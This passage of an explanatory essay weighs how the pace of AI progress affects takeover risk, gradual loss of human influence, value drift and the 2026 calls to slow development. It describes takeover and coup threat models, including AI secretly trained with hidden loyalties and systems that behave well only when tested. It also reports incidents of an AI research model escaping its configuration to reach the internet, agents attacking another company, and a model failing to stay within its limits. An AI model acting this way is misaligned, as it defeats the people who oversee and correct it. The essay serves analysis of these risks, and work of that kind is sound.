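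Kokotajlo later identified a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. If a developer has 100 secret methods and its rival discovers 25 a month, the developer is four months ahead. If the rival's research becomes eight times as fast, the rival discovers 200 methods a month and can match the same 100 in half a month. To stay four months ahead, the developer would need 800 secret methods.

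A developer that relies mostly on public research can't easily build up secrets that fast, because every new public idea also helps its rivals. In the example, its lead and the doubling time both fall to half a month, so it stays only twice as capable as its rival. A developer would become 256 times as capable only if its lead stayed at four months while everything else sped up, which could happen if it did most of the important research itself and kept it secret. Kokotajlo thinks a company with about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

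### Why capability is not the same as power

A developer with systems 256 times as capable as its rival's wouldn't have 256 times as much power, because it would still need electricity, chips and permission to operate, and a government could send police to its data centres. In Grace's discussion of Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

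A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. To gain it from a lead alone, the team would have to be nearly four and a half years ahead if capability doubled every four months, but less than seven months ahead if it doubled every half-month. A company with a $100 billion budget would need a factor of only about 100, or a lead of a little over three months at the faster pace. Faster doubling and large budgets therefore weaken Christiano's objection, though he also expects governments to confiscate the assets of a firm that threatened to dominate the economy.

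Grace also argues that all the copies of an AI system could together be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if thousands of organisations used them for different purposes. Most technologies spread this way, because inventors usually earn more by selling what they make than by keeping it to themselves.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, but never used its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have. One doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the German invasion. The American government may also not have wanted to try, which is another reason a technological lead doesn't automatically bring power.

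A group can also gain more power than its technology alone would give it. Participants pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they also had many local allies, and European diseases had devastated the population. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. It wouldn't need to be stronger than everyone else combined if some of them fought for it.

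### How a small group could seize power

A developer might also take control of a government from within. Kokotajlo imagines a company using advanced AI to do this through lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group of people could use AI to seize power illegitimately.

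A coup, like a dictatorship, has always depended on soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in three ways:

- A head of state or other leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone at a developer could secretly train AI systems to serve a hidden master. If armies and ministries then adopted these systems, the plotter could activate them all at once.
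- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Speed affects these dangers differently. Exclusive access becomes far more valuable when progress is fast, because a few months' lead can then give a much larger advantage. Loyal AI soldiers would be dangerous even if an army took 20 years to introduce them. Hidden loyalties in AI systems could also spread slowly, though a fast takeoff would leave investigators less time to find them before armies and ministries depended on those systems.

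This complicates Scheuerman's argument, because the people who keep the most influence when change is fast are also the ones others most need to restrain. If only executives can react in time, people may want to give them more power in an emergency, but a head of government is also one of the people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup. The leaders of an AI developer are in a similar position, because they can react even faster and may have the best systems.

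Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access to powerful AI with several institutions. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could check the president's claims much faster. Governments could also require military AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. These measures take time to set up, so they would do little good if developers and governments waited until a takeoff to start.

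### Shaping a system beforehand and correcting it later

In a sudden takeover by a single system, influence belongs almost entirely to people who acted beforehand. They include the researchers who trained the system, the managers who approved it and any legislators who had set limits on both groups. Once the system is in control, nobody else can change its goals. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, concludes that if a takeoff could be this fast, getting an AI's values right at the first attempt becomes much more important.

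In a sudden takeover, ordinary citizens could have had influence only by persuading a legislature or a developer to act while the danger was still hypothetical. This is difficult because most laws follow visible harm. People who were too young to take part, or who discovered the problem only when the system took over, would have had no influence.

When change is slow, many more people can intervene, and they don't have to predict problems in advance. Users can complain, customers can switch to another supplier, and regulators can fine a company and check a year later whether its products have improved. For example, after users noticed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version within days.

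A simple model shows why the pace of change matters for correction. Suppose an AI system moves 10 points a year away from what its users want, and once a year their complaints close half the gap. The gap never exceeds 20 points before a correction or 10 points after it. Without corrections, it would reach 100 points after ten years.

If the system changes ten times as fast and users still respond once a year, the gap before each correction approaches 200 points instead of 20. Suppose users can no longer correct the system once the gap exceeds 150 points, perhaps because it has learned to ignore them or they have come to depend on it. The slow system never gets near that limit, but the fast one crosses it in the third year, and its users lose their influence even though they are as diligent as the slow system's users.

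In the model, even the slow system would pass 150 points after 15 years if the complaints had no effect. Users can correct a system only if they notice the problem and the supplier has a reason to listen. As people gradually lose influence, they may stop noticing the problem, and the supplier may no longer have a reason to listen to them.

### Whether anyone has ever chosen the future

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel questions whether people have much control over the future to lose. He points out that nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states, slavery and stricter hierarchies should follow, and that nobody really chose the modern world either. He argues that as long as societies compete or drift at random, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He allows that a few groups, such as the early Christians,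 have had a fairly lasting influence.

Garfinkel still thinks AI could lead to a terrible future, but he prefers to describe the danger more precisely, for example by saying that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. He compares this to the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have no less control over the distant future than foragers did 20,000 years ago, but far less over their own lives.

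Future people might also be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future through strong coordination and lock-in. Garfinkel notes that missing that chance would be a loss only if the people who took control would have chosen a better future than the one that came about without them.

None of these dangers requires AI systems to disobey their users. Garfinkel's example of a missed chance is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. It failed because of politics rather than the bomb's design.

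Some readers defended a modified form of the original worry. One said that humanity may never have controlled its future but has had the potential to, and that AI could destroy this potential. Another suggested that the transition to AI control would be humanity's first and last opportunity to shape what comes next. This second reply makes the stakes very high, but it assumes that AI will take control whatever people do.

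A third reader argued that AI could make possible futures that people today would like much less than the ones humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel agreed, but said that foragers could have made the same complaint about farming. He thinks the transition to AI could be much worse by present values than farming was by the values of foragers, but he treats this as separate from whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome.

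Garfinkel is probably right that no generation has chosen its future as a whole. But people can have influence without that much control, and they have often changed the course of developments that nobody chose.

Reformers changed how the Industrial Revolution affected children, for example, even though nobody had planned the revolution itself. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford, England, in 1771. In 1833, after decades of campaigning, the British parliament limited children's working hours in textile mills and created paid inspectors to enforce the limits. The law came 62 years after Arkwright's mill opened, but factories still employed enough children for it to matter.

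According to Kokotajlo, Christiano once said that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. At 10 times the speed, those 62 years would shrink to about six, and a legislature as slow as the EU's might just manage to respond in time. At 100 times the speed, the reformers would have had about seven months.

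## Whether the objection is to the pace or to the direction

Losing influence matters less to people who like the direction of change. Children in English cotton mills had no say in the 1833 law that shortened their working day, but they still benefited from it. So anyone who fears fast change because it would take away people's influence also has to explain what would go wrong once they lost it. In 2023 Hanson pressed his guests on whether they objected to the pace of change or its direction, and they gave quite different answers.

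### Hanson's case that descendants will be "unaligned" anyway

Hanson applies the word "unaligned" to future humans as well as machines. He sees no fixed human core that would keep values stable as change speeds up, so he expects our descendants' values to be very different from ours before long, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

He had made much of this argument a decade earlier in a reply to the AI risk writers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which a blogger later reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines far better than people at everything from manufacturing to strategy would have no reason to bargain with us, and might incidentally destroy what we value. Hanson quoted the warning but replaced their words for machines with "descendants". He thought it made just as much sense that way, because the danger comes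 from newcomers who have more power and different values, whatever they are made of.

Pace matters in this argument because it determines which generations are alive at the same time. If each 25-year generation keeps 99 per cent of what the last one valued, as assumed earlier, two people born 50 years apart differ in about 2 per cent of their values. If change speeds up fiftyfold, they differ in about 63 per cent, and both are still alive at the same time. An old person in Hanson's fast future would live among much more powerful people who were about as foreign to them as we would be to the ancient Greeks. Hanson allows on Overcoming Bias that such descendants might hide their intentions, then rebel and take the property or even the lives of older generations.

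Hanson therefore also thinks pace matters, because faster change makes conflict between generations more likely, although slower drift could eventually change values just as much.

The 63 per cent figure is based on the assumption that every change takes values further from where they started. Hanson has also compared value change to a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction and some steps undo earlier ones. Distance from the start then typically grows with the square root of the number of steps. Fifty times as many steps in a lifetime would take values only about seven times as far, which is still a large change.

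The blogger who reposted Hanson's comment objected to the word "descendants". People could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their descendant, but they wouldn't treat it like a child, so anyone who uses the word for AI has to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. Another reader pointed out that new generations have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate the old ones.

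Hanson answers by forecasting that AIs will start out with many human values. He expects those values to drift along with ours until AIs dominate the economy, and then to drift with less human influence. If he is wrong about the values AIs start with, the comparison with children fails, however slowly those values change.

### Aaronson on continuity and time to adjust

Aaronson cares about continuity as well as the chance to influence what comes next. In Lantz's paraphrase, he says he has little in common with his two-year-old self but still identifies with that child, because he can identify with himself at 30, who could identify with himself at 20, and so on back.

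A chain like this depends on the size of each step, so continuity doesn't by itself require slow change. In the earlier example, each step would still be 1 per cent if the steps came a hundred times faster.

Hanson similarly replied that each new version of an AI won't differ much from the last. Aaronson answered that an AI that improves itself seems to introduce a break. Hanson thinks the break that bothers people is the one between human minds and all other minds. When he presses people on the foom story, many concede that their real problem is how different AI will be, and that foom only makes the difference arrive sooner.

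If Hanson has described these conversations accurately, many people who talk about the speed of change are worried about its direction. But Aaronson pointed out to him that Yudkowsky and his followers fear trivial goals, not just any difference. Aaronson himself has trouble imagining a system clever enough to take over the world and yet uninteresting.

Aaronson also thinks people may need time to get used to change. He said Plato would probably find the modern world bewildering at first, but might find it ordinary after a decade here. On that estimate, a person can absorb about 25 centuries of change in ten years, or 250 times the historical pace. But Plato would have help from people who already understood the modern world, whereas nobody would yet understand a very fast change while it was happening.

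Hanson thinks "we" would still adapt if the economy doubled every year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks people are barely keeping up with the present rate of change. He asked Hanson whom he meant by "we", and Hanson said whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. Those could be AIs, so Hanson's claim could be true even if humans failed to adapt.

### Grace and Mowshowitz on where change might lead

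Grace doubts that human values have changed as much as Hanson thinks. She distinguishes instrumental values, which people hold because they serve some other purpose, from core values such as experiencing happiness. She thinks instrumental values have changed a great deal and core values much less. She wouldn't mind if she came to enjoy some other food instead of broccoli, but she would mind if she stopped valuing food she enjoys.

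Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubts that people can tell their core values from their instrumental ones. Someone who wants both money and friends may not know which one they want for the sake of the other.

Hanson then asked how abstract people's values are. A listener may not mind if one song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as people still like music. The listener might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something else equally complex and skilful. He sees no principle for deciding which level of abstraction matters. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value.

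This disagreement affects how fast values seem to be changing. Favourite songs change within a few years, but people have made music for tens of thousands of years, so drift looks rapid if we count taste in songs and almost absent if we count only the love of music. Estimates such as 1 per cent per generation therefore mean little unless we know which values they cover.

Grace's other objection is that AIs may not experience anything. She said she wouldn't like a world in which all that happens is that a number in a ledger gets bigger. Hanson thought the market could solve this cheaply. He guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for an AI cook or driver that had experiences, and that the easiest way to build one that seemed conscious might be to make it conscious. Grace suspected that some customers would prefer servants without feelings.

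Customers can check only how an AI behaves, so they would pay for a convincing impression of experience whether or not the AI had any. Hanson admits that nobody will ever have physical proof of consciousness, so his solution is hard to rely on. A world of AIs without experience could look like a success to everyone who bought them.

Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from history. He would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, although they aren't his own. He also thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of today's world and see much good in it, including the end of slavery. Hanson said they might hate that people now talk back to authority, indulge themselves, and no longer worship the old gods or honour their family lines. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was practical, so a Greek who learned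 there was no longer a practical reason to worship Apollo might stop.

He thinks this tolerable range comes from how biological humans work, and he doesn't expect AI to stay within it by default. He argues that most possible arrangements of matter are bad, so a change that nothing keeps within human limits will probably be bad.

Hanson and Mowshowitz extrapolate from the same few thousand years of human history. Hanson stresses how much human values have varied, while Mowshowitz stresses that he could live with nearly all the variants. That history includes no societies of non-human minds, so it can't show who is right about AI. Mowshowitz also judges past cultures by values he partly inherited from them, so it isn't surprising that he finds most of them acceptable.

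Even Hanson would not accept every future with AI. Mowshowitz asked him how bad the future would have to be before he wished that nobody had built AI. Hanson said that to wish that, he would have to prefer a future in which humanity lived on for some years and then went extinct. He would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with vast uniformity, but he doesn't expect them to. He and Mowshowitz disagree on this point mainly about what is likely.

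### Yudkowsky's claim about the end state

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes the most extreme claim about direction. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals, so his claim leaves room for moral progress. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a designer who got everything right except one thing that humans value could still produce a dull or empty future.

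One way to explain this is to treat value as the product of several factors. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses this idea in *Better Futures* (2025) as part of his case that a very good future is a narrow target. Suppose a future's worth depends equally on five things, such as happiness, freedom and variety. If one falls to zero, adding the five leaves 80 per cent of the value, whereas multiplying them leaves nothing. If all five fall to 80 per cent, multiplying leaves only 33 per cent. The fragility of value therefore depends heavily on whether one good thing can make up for the lack of another, and people disagree about that.

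Hanson read Yudkowsky's essay and still disagreed. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that human history looks lucky to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. He also guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well get bored with repetition, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. He thought pleasure and pain were moderately likely, and boredom and humour unlikely, in an AI that had improved itself from badly designed code and wanted only paperclips.

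One reader thought a badly chosen goal would empty the future only if a single agent could pursue it without rivals. Competition among many agents with different goals might keep the world complex. If so, the number of actors affects the direction of change as well as the distribution of power. But a complex world isn't necessarily a good one, because competition could preserve variety that no human would care about.

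Pace matters to Yudkowsky's forecast because, in the foom scenario, nobody has time to correct an AI's mistaken goal. It hardly affects his judgement of the result, since a universe full of paperclips would be just as empty of value if the process took ten thousand years.

### Whether the fear is only partiality

Hanson suspects that much of what people say about direction comes from a feeling he calls partiality, which means favouring one's own side of some division, such as natives over foreigners. After his conversations, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that the best single explanation for the disagreement is how strongly people "other" the AIs, or see them as "them" instead of "us".

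Hanson says that people who do this tend to think AIs will be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring together. They also tend to think that human values change slowly and for good reasons. He treats this combination of opinions as evidence of partiality, because he finds it hard to explain otherwise.

But the opinions might go together because someone who believes that AI training produces alien goals would reasonably expect deception too, even without disliking machines. Hanson also relied on his impressions of little more than a dozen conversations, mostly with people who had strong views about AI.

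A reader suggested that Hanson imagines AIs with values that differ from ours, while many of his opponents imagine something without values, like a swarm of tiny machines that mindlessly copy themselves. If those opponents are right, the comparison to people who look down on foreigners does not apply to them, because everyone agrees that some things have no values.

Hanson also argues on evolutionary grounds that partiality towards biological humans is a mistake. Loyalty to a family or a region helps to spread the genes and ideas of those who feel it, so he calls these groups "fertile factions". Loyalty to one's own generation against later ones doesn't help in this way, and neither would a ban on leaving Earth, even if it stopped earthlings from becoming a minority. He thinks people have extended a useful instinct to cases where it no longer serves them. AIs could carry on human ideas even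 though they have no human genes, so he counts them as potential allies of the human lineage.

Aaronson answered that deciding what he ought to be partial to takes moral reasoning, and that evolution can't settle it. He also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate others from wanting it to survive, which he thinks many more people would defend. This is a good reply. Hanson's theory may explain why people feel uneasy about AI, but an instinct that evolved can still respond to a real danger.

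In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith answers the charge by pointing out that people such as Yudkowsky generally care about the welfare of any AI that can be happy, and don't object to its mind running on silicon. He also argues that some differences justify fear. For example, if Bob differs from his neighbours in liking murder, they are right to keep him away from power.

Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims, that AIs will resemble us more than worried people expect and that future humans will resemble us less. He finds the first claim poorly supported. Training an AI to do a human job doesn't guarantee that it will have human-like values, and laws against violence may not protect people once AIs have most of the power to use it.

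Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. Hanson often reminds people that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't stop values from changing. Carlsmith replies that this test nearly always gives the same answer, because almost everyone is glad that history produced people who share their values. Even a future population that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that earlier generations hadn't stopped values from changing.

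He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad about the change after thinking it through. Aristotle defended slavery. If good arguments could have convinced him that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values change. In his view, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror, but says that if Hanson is right, people who care about the future have a reason to steer human values as well as AI. Carlsmith finds that conclusion uncomfortable and thinks the discomfort deserves attention. Hanson fears the global control that such steering would require.

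### Law instead of shared values

Hanson proposes a way to live with descendants whose values nobody can control. In his post *Prefer Law To Values*, he argues that if others get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, it doesn't matter much what they want. He compares a world of far more capable robots to a country someone plans to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need residents who obey the law and respect property.

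Aaronson disagreed. He said a Jewish family thinking of returning to Europe in the 1930s might have found acceptable laws in some countries, but would have been wise to look at the culture too. Laws and culture change together, and a powerful group with alien values could rewrite the laws.

Hanson replied that law and competition restrain large corporations, whatever their employees value. Aaronson pointed out that corporations consist of people, and that when a company does something terrible there is usually someone to blame. Hanson thinks the law could hold AIs accountable in much the same way.

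*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that law protects the weak because anyone who attacks them faces a much stronger group committed to enforcing it. This works as long as most of that group, weighted by power, stays committed. If any set of agents would have reasons to stay committed, humans are probably safe. But if the commitment depends on human traits such as empathy or conformism, then law relies on the same values that Hanson wants it to replace, and the commitment might not survive once AIs hold most of the power.

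Trade may also be worth much less than goodwill. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what people gain by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if everyone in it wanted most of all to please them. The comparison explains why people might want an AI to share their values even if the law worked perfectly, though it doesn't show that anyone can build such an AI.

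The philosopher David Chalmers favoured AI systems with values that people could prove would always remain benign. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds by suggesting that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He considers contracts easier and safer, and says they have many successful historical precedents.

Pace affects contracts as well. If change speeds up fiftyfold, a 40-year contract must survive as much change as 2,000 years would bring at today's rate. Few institutions have lasted that long, and someone still has to enforce the contract when it ends. Law could protect people alive during the transition, but it wouldn't address Grace's worry that the long-term future might contain little that she considers good.

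### Three cases that separate pace from direction

Three invented cases help to separate the speed of the foom story from its terrible result.

In one scenario, values drift for 10,000 years. Each generation approves of the small changes it makes, no violent takeover occurs, and the result is a world that people today would consider worthless even if they fully understood it. Someone who objects to this outcome objects to the direction of the drift.

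In another case, a society makes two centuries of moral progress in five years. It ends practices that its members would have condemned after careful thought, and nearly everyone later agrees that the result is better. Any objection has to be to the process, for example that most people had no say or that many old people could not adjust. In practice, people living through such a change may also be unable to tell whether it is good.

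The remaining case varies only whether the same worthless world arrives after ten years or a thousand. The table shows the answers that the participants' stated reasons suggest, although none of the participants answered these exact questions.

| | Slow path to a worthless end | Fast path to an end people would endorse | The same worthless end after 10 or 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | Easier to accept, since each generation changes only a little | Worrying if people had no influence | 1,000 years is clearly better |
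| Grace | Bad | Good, if the end includes experience | Bad either way |
| Mowshowitz | Bad | Good, although people might struggle to adapt | Bad either way |
| Yudkowsky | Bad | Good | Almost equally bad |
| Hanson | Very strange descendants are likely anyway, but a worthless end is not | Good, if law prevents conflict between generations | Conflict is more likely in the ten-year version |

Aaronson's reason for preferring a thousand years partly disappears in the last case. He wants people to have time to influence what replaces them, and their influence might lead to a different end. The example fixes the end, which removes the main benefit of going slowly. For someone who values influence because it leads to better results, pace matters mostly because it can change the direction.

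There are still some reasons to prefer the slow version. The living avoid a sudden upheaval, and more good years pass before the worthless world arrives. How much the pace matters depends on how far ahead a person looks. If value declines at a steady rate to zero, the thousand-year version preserves about 495 more years' worth of it than the ten-year version, which is about one two-millionth of a future that lasts a billion years. But someone who cares only about the next 50 years would lose 90 per cent of the value in the fast version and 2.5 per cent in the slow one.

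### A worked example with discount rates

Hanson has made the same point more generally, writing that faster change can make value drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which a person values a benefit less for each year they have to wait for it.

A simple model illustrates his remark. Suppose that without drift the world would produce one unit of value each year, judged by today's standards. Drift reduces this at a rate s, so the world produces only e^(−st) units in year t. Someone with discount rate d gives that year a weight of e^(−dt). The total over all future years is 1/d without drift and 1/(d + s) with it, so drift destroys a share s/(d + s) of what the future is worth to that person.

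The table shows what happens when the drift rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent a year.

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a benefit 100 years away | Share lost at 1% drift | Share lost at 2% drift | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1.4% | 25% | 41.7% | 58.8% | 17 points |
| 100% | practically zero | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1 point |

A very patient person loses nearly everything at either speed, and a very impatient one cares about the next year or two, when little has changed. Doubling the speed matters most to someone in between, who cares about their own lifetime and perhaps their grandchildren's but not much about the year 5000.

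In this model, doubling the drift rate raises the share lost by at most about 17 percentage points, but a larger speed-up can raise it much more. Drift of 1 per cent per generation is about 0.04 per cent a year. If drift becomes a hundred times faster, or 4 per cent a year, the share lost rises from 9 to 91 per cent for someone who discounts at 0.4 per cent a year.

The model is only an illustration, and its most important assumption is that values drift towards a worthless end state. If the end state is instead worth a fraction v of today's world, the share lost becomes (1 − v) × s/(d + s). At a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, doubling the speed increases the loss by less than 2 points if v = 0.9, compared with 17 points if the end state is worthless. If the end state is 50 per cent better than today's world (v = 1.5), doubling the speed produces a gain of nearly 9 points. Whether speed is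 harmful or helpful therefore depends on the direction of change, and the discount rate affects how much speed matters.

The model also assumes that the amount of value would stay constant without drift. In *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord uses a more general formula that lets population, welfare and the chance of survival vary over time. He shows that some comparisons don't depend on the discount rate, provided the choice doesn't alter the pattern of future risk. Speeding up drift changes how value is spread over time, so the discount rate still matters here. Faster technological change might also make people richer or raise the risk of extinction, and either effect could outweigh that of the drift.

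Some discount rates already include an allowance for value drift. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* treats it as one component of the rate, and a donor who used such a rate in this model would count drift twice. If drift accounted for 1 percentage point of a 1.4 per cent rate, d should be 0.4 per cent, and the loss from doubling the speed would be about 12 points instead of 17.

Whether people should discount the future at all is also debatable. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky opposes discounting for its own sake. As the discount rate approaches zero, the share lost approaches 100 per cent at any speed of drift, so the model fits his view that direction matters far more than pace.

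Hanson had a different doubt. He thinks altruistic people should discount by how much the world changes rather than by calendar time. If change doubles in speed, s and d both double, so s/(d + s) stays the same. On that view, pace doesn't affect how much is lost to value drift, even for people with intermediate rates. But people would still age no faster, so a 70-year-old would have half as much time, relative to events, to adjust or object.

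### Hanson's later worry about pace

Hanson has since given pace a larger role. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he describes the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of the 1700s. They faced poverty, war and famine, so harmful customs tended to die out with the cultures that adopted them. Peasant cultures also changed slowly. Since then they have largely merged into one rich world culture that faces little of that pressure and celebrates people who change it. He thinks it therefore changes in random or harmful ways, and gives low fertility as an example.

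A culture can get into this kind of trouble because it changes faster than it removes its mistakes. A culture that adopts ten new customs a century, five of them harmful, and drops five harmful customs in the same period stays roughly as healthy as it was. If it adopts a hundred, still half of them harmful, but drops only five harmful ones, it accumulates 45 harmful customs in a century.

In episode 235 of The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that the present rate of change is close to unprecedented and "should also scare us". He warned against assuming that change will keep working out just because it has so far. This weakens an argument he made in 2023, when he told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. Selection can produce such descendants only if it keeps up with the changes.

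## What slowing down would and would not prevent

If people and institutions can't correct mistakes as fast as change produces them, slowing AI development is an obvious remedy. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and two companies held back some of their own training. But a slowdown only provides time, so its value depends on how people use that time.

### What people could do with extra time

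Slowing down gives a developer more time to find the flaws that would let a system take control. Suppose a system has ten such flaws, and each month of testing has an even chance of finding each one that remains. The chance that none is left is about 0.1 per cent after one month, 26 per cent after three and 85 per cent after six. If a single flaw is enough for a takeover, the delay has to last several months to help much. But even a long delay wouldn't help against a system that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

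When people lose influence gradually, they have much longer to correct mistakes, but the slower pace can make those mistakes harder to notice. In the earlier growth calculation, the share of the economy that people direct never falls by more than about 2.5 percentage points a year in the slower case, but falls by about 13 points in the first year of the faster one. If people protest only when they lose more than 5 points in a year, they will protest in the faster case but never in the slower one, even though their share heads towards zero in both.

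Now suppose people protest when their share of influence drops below half. The slower pace then helps a great deal, because they have about 22 years instead of 2.2 before the share falls from half to 10 per cent. Extra time is therefore much more useful if people track how much influence they have left, as well as how fast it is changing.

Safety researchers could also use the time to catch up. This would reduce the risk of a sudden takeover only if developers slowed capabilities work more than safety work. If both slowed equally, safety would be just as far behind when the dangerous system arrived. But some safety research needs advanced systems to study. Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that if people in 1960 had thought about computers for 20 years before making any, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

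Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if each AI does what its designers intend, so more safety research of the usual kind would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment than to prevent a sudden takeover. Better safety methods could even speed up gradual disempowerment, since a hospital, for example, will presumably hand more decisions to an AI it trusts.

A slower pace could also let more people and institutions take part. Two extra years before a takeover might be enough for a legislature to require safety tests, but six extra weeks would not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

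Voters and unions would have more time to respond to a gradual change, but they lose leverage as employers and governments come to need them less. Competition would also continue. In the earlier example of two companies, the one that left its decisions to AI became twice as large as its cautious rival in 25 years. If slower AI progress cut the gap between their growth rates from 3 percentage points to 1, the same lead would take about 73 years to build, but the cautious managers would still have a reason to hand over more decisions.

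### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and said that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because these don't yet exist, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter that went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

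The signatories of the July statement included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who could presumably have pressed their own companies to slow down. The statement said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3.

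A fine of 2 points for racing would solve the problem, because each developer would then do better by slowing down, no matter what the other did. But someone would have to find out who is racing and impose the fine.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed almost immediately. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

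President Donald Trump refused to slow AI down. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Without federal action, American developers can rely only on one another's promises to slow down, and each still has the same reason to race.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November, in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow it by law instead. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before each training run, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. A regulator could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards.

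Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones, which would directly slow the software feedback loop. Suppose each new model doubles the software level and the developer waits 60 days before using it for research. Ten doublings would then take at least 18 months, compared with about 13 in the earlier example with r = 2, and no doubling could come within five days of the previous one. But the wait would do little about gradual change, because customers could still use the new model immediately.

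A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. A developer would have to show that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. OpenAI wants to track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist admitted that companies calculate it differently. UA.News points out that the proposal gives government no clear role and specifies no consequences for companies that break the rules.

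### What the companies paused

OpenAI slowed some of its work after its agents attacked another company in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for what it does. The pause covered the newest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

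In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this only on 23 October.

Late in September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By 26 November, OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

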